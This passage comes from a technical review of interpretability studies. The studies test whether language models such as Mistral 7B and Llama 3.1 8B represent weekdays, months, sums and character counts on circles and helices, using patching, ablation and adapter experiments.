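They also compared a plane from the sparse autoencoder with one fitted using the weekday labels, both at layer 8 of Mistral. At that layer, the fitted plane had a slightly stronger effect, with an average logit difference of −2.58 against −2.01 (more negative is stronger). At layer 6, the same fitted plane had almost no effect (0.029), while the autoencoder's plane still reached −2.32. The fit with labels had apparently captured details of layer 8 that did not apply at layer 6.

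Finally, Engels and colleagues moved the activation to many other angles and distances from the centre of the plane. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle, and they conclude that the angle encodes the day. Seven separate clusters could give the same result. If later layers select the day whose centroid has the largest dot product with the activation, and all seven centroids are equally long, the answer depends only on the angle. The interventions are strong evidence that the plane encodes the day, but weaker evidence that the model calculates by moving around the circle.

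### Months on a circle, sums in base 10

Feucht and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by rotating a circle of months. If it does, the circle should be present where the model combines the month with the number six.

To find that place, they trained small subspaces so that patching them would change the answer in a predicted way. They could change the month or the number separately, with over 95% success, at the last token just before the feed-forward network of layer 18. Just after that network, they could no longer do this cleanly, but could patch the answer instead. Weekdays, hours and ordinary addition followed the same pattern. With circular probes, they found the months in a circle at the month token, but could not reliably find a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

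Feucht and colleagues showed what the model computes at layer 18 by patching activations between tasks. When they patched the activation for 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, the month that 14 corresponds to. When they patched the activation for "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to output 14, and sometimes 114. These two answers made up more than 60% of cases, and the model never output a month.

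The activations also distinguished questions whose sums were 3 and 15, although March is the answer to both. On a circle with a period of 12, both sums would fall on the same point. The model must therefore calculate the ordinary sum first and convert it to a month later. It can get the sum right and still fail to convert it. Patching revealed the correct sum for 63% of the questions the model answered incorrectly, such as twenty months after October.

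Feucht and colleagues used trained subspaces, which can exploit dormant directions. But a dormant direction would not easily explain why patches between different tasks produce the predicted number or month. The 28 neurons they identified are further evidence, because switching them off lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the same feed-forward network lowered it only to 86%.

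To change the sum through its base-10 circles, they had to enlarge the circles tenfold, so other parts of the activation probably carry the sum too. They studied only one model and questions that involve addition, and did not work out how the model converts the sum back to a month.

These results are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues. The circle at the input token identifies the month, and replacing one month with another there changes the answer. The model then uses a different representation for the addition. A shape can therefore have a causal effect without being the space in which the model calculates.

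### Between Monday and Tuesday

A circle fitted to the weekdays also includes the points between them. Engels and colleagues noticed that weekday activations lie only at the corners of a heptagon, and looked for inputs that might fall between them. In Mistral 7B, phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. They concluded that the model can place intermediate times at the expected points on the circle.

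Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but interpret them differently. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. If time advanced evenly around the ring, the shifts would reach about 25° in each direction. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

They then tested whether the model uses these shifts. They gave it prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation halfway to the next or previous day along the ring. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally long step along the difference between late and early prompts made the prediction 1.1 hours later or, in the opposite direction, 1.8 hours earlier. This is a much stronger comparison than a random direction because it shows that the method can detect an effect on time. The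 model represents the time of day almost entirely outside the plane of the weekdays.

#### Sensitivity around the ring

Gupta and colleagues also drew a smooth closed curve through the seven centroids and moved the activation around it at layer 2. The output changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly between days. Earlier research suggests that models are less sensitive to small changes around activations that occur naturally. Sensitivity at layer 28 had seven minima, one at each day. These are the ratios of sensitivity between the days to sensitivity at the days:

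| Model | Changes along the ring | Average over all directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.71 | 1.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 1.01 |

The evidence for separate states is therefore strong in two models for movement along the ring, but weak in GPT-2 XL. Part of the pattern comes from the scores of the weekday names, but the pattern remained when the researchers excluded those names from the output. They caution that low sensitivity may not reliably identify natural activations.

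Their result also explains an apparent conflict with Wurgaft and colleagues, who had found that the output changes smoothly as the activation moves around a weekday ring. Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation at layer 28, close to the output. On the same prompts, moving it at layer 2 made the output change in steps.

#### What fills the gaps

Uncertainty about the day did not fill the gaps between days on the ring. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations moved towards the centre of the ring as the two days became equally likely. They stayed close to the line from the centre to one of the two days instead of moving along the arc between them. The pattern was clear for days two or three apart, but neighbouring days were too close to separate cleanly.

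Activations from natural text seem to fill the ring, mostly because the context of each excerpt shifts all seven days together. Gupta and colleagues plotted the activations for thousands of web excerpts that end in a weekday. Those for a single day had a typical scatter of 0.65 ring radii, while neighbouring days are only 0.90 apart. To find the cause, they replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23, leaving seven distinct clusters.

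The circular order of the seven days still holds after all of this, but the evidence does not show that the arcs between the days represent anything. Weekdays are also discrete, so the result may not extend to years, colours or other quantities with intermediate values.

### A sharper helix for character counts

The number of characters in a line takes many more values than the weekday, so its curve has far fewer gaps. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* reports that an ideal helix fits the counts from 20 to 150 in Llama 3.1 8B with an R² of 0.69. The helix has a period of 155 characters, so it completes only 0.84 of a turn over this range, and a smooth curve without a period could look much the same. When the range was extended to 300, the activations did not make a second turn and R² fell to 0.18.

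They then trained small sets of additional weights, called adapters, to improve the model. One adapter learned from correct line breaks and another only from the ideal helix. The second experiment also had a counterpart for questions about months, with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 as the target. To test whether the sharper shape explained the improvement, the researchers patched only its coordinates from the trained model into the original one:

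| Model | R² of the helix | Line-break error, in characters | Accuracy on months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 13.5 | 36.3% |
| Trained on correct answers | 0.73 | 4.6 | 71.9% |
| Trained on the ideal shape | 0.93 | 7.3 | 73.3% |
| Original with the sharpened shape patched in | – | 12.9 | 37.3% |

Patching the helix recovers about a tenth of the improvement from training on the shape, and patching the circles recovers even less. The original model may still use the shape, because its coordinates on the shape may already have been accurate enough, with the errors arising elsewhere. Patching the 16 directions in which the trained and original models differed most raised accuracy on months to 68.9%. Those directions mainly carried the sum, which the training had not targeted.

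An ablation gives more direct evidence about what the original model uses. Removing the first three principal components of the centroids raised the error for 150-character lines from 7.6 to 22.5, while removing three random dimensions had no effect. But removing the three directions of the helix probes had little effect on lines within the fitted range.

One possible reason is that a decoding probe may not point along the direction in which the quantity varies. Suppose an activation is (s + e, e), where s is the count and e is unrelated noise. The probe (1, −1) recovers s exactly because it cancels the noise. Removing that direction leaves (s/2 + e, s/2 + e), so each coordinate still contains half the count. The centroids vary along the first axis, and removing that axis leaves only e. Directions from an encoding regression or from the centroids are therefore usually better for an intervention.

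The training runs also included controls on the shape itself. For months, assigning the values to the wrong points on the circles lowered accuracy to 10.2%. Using an evenly spaced line as the target raised accuracy to only 60.5%, compared with 73.3% for the circles. The shape helped much less for character counts, where training a single direction to give the correct count reduced the error to 7.9 characters, compared with 7.3 for the helix.
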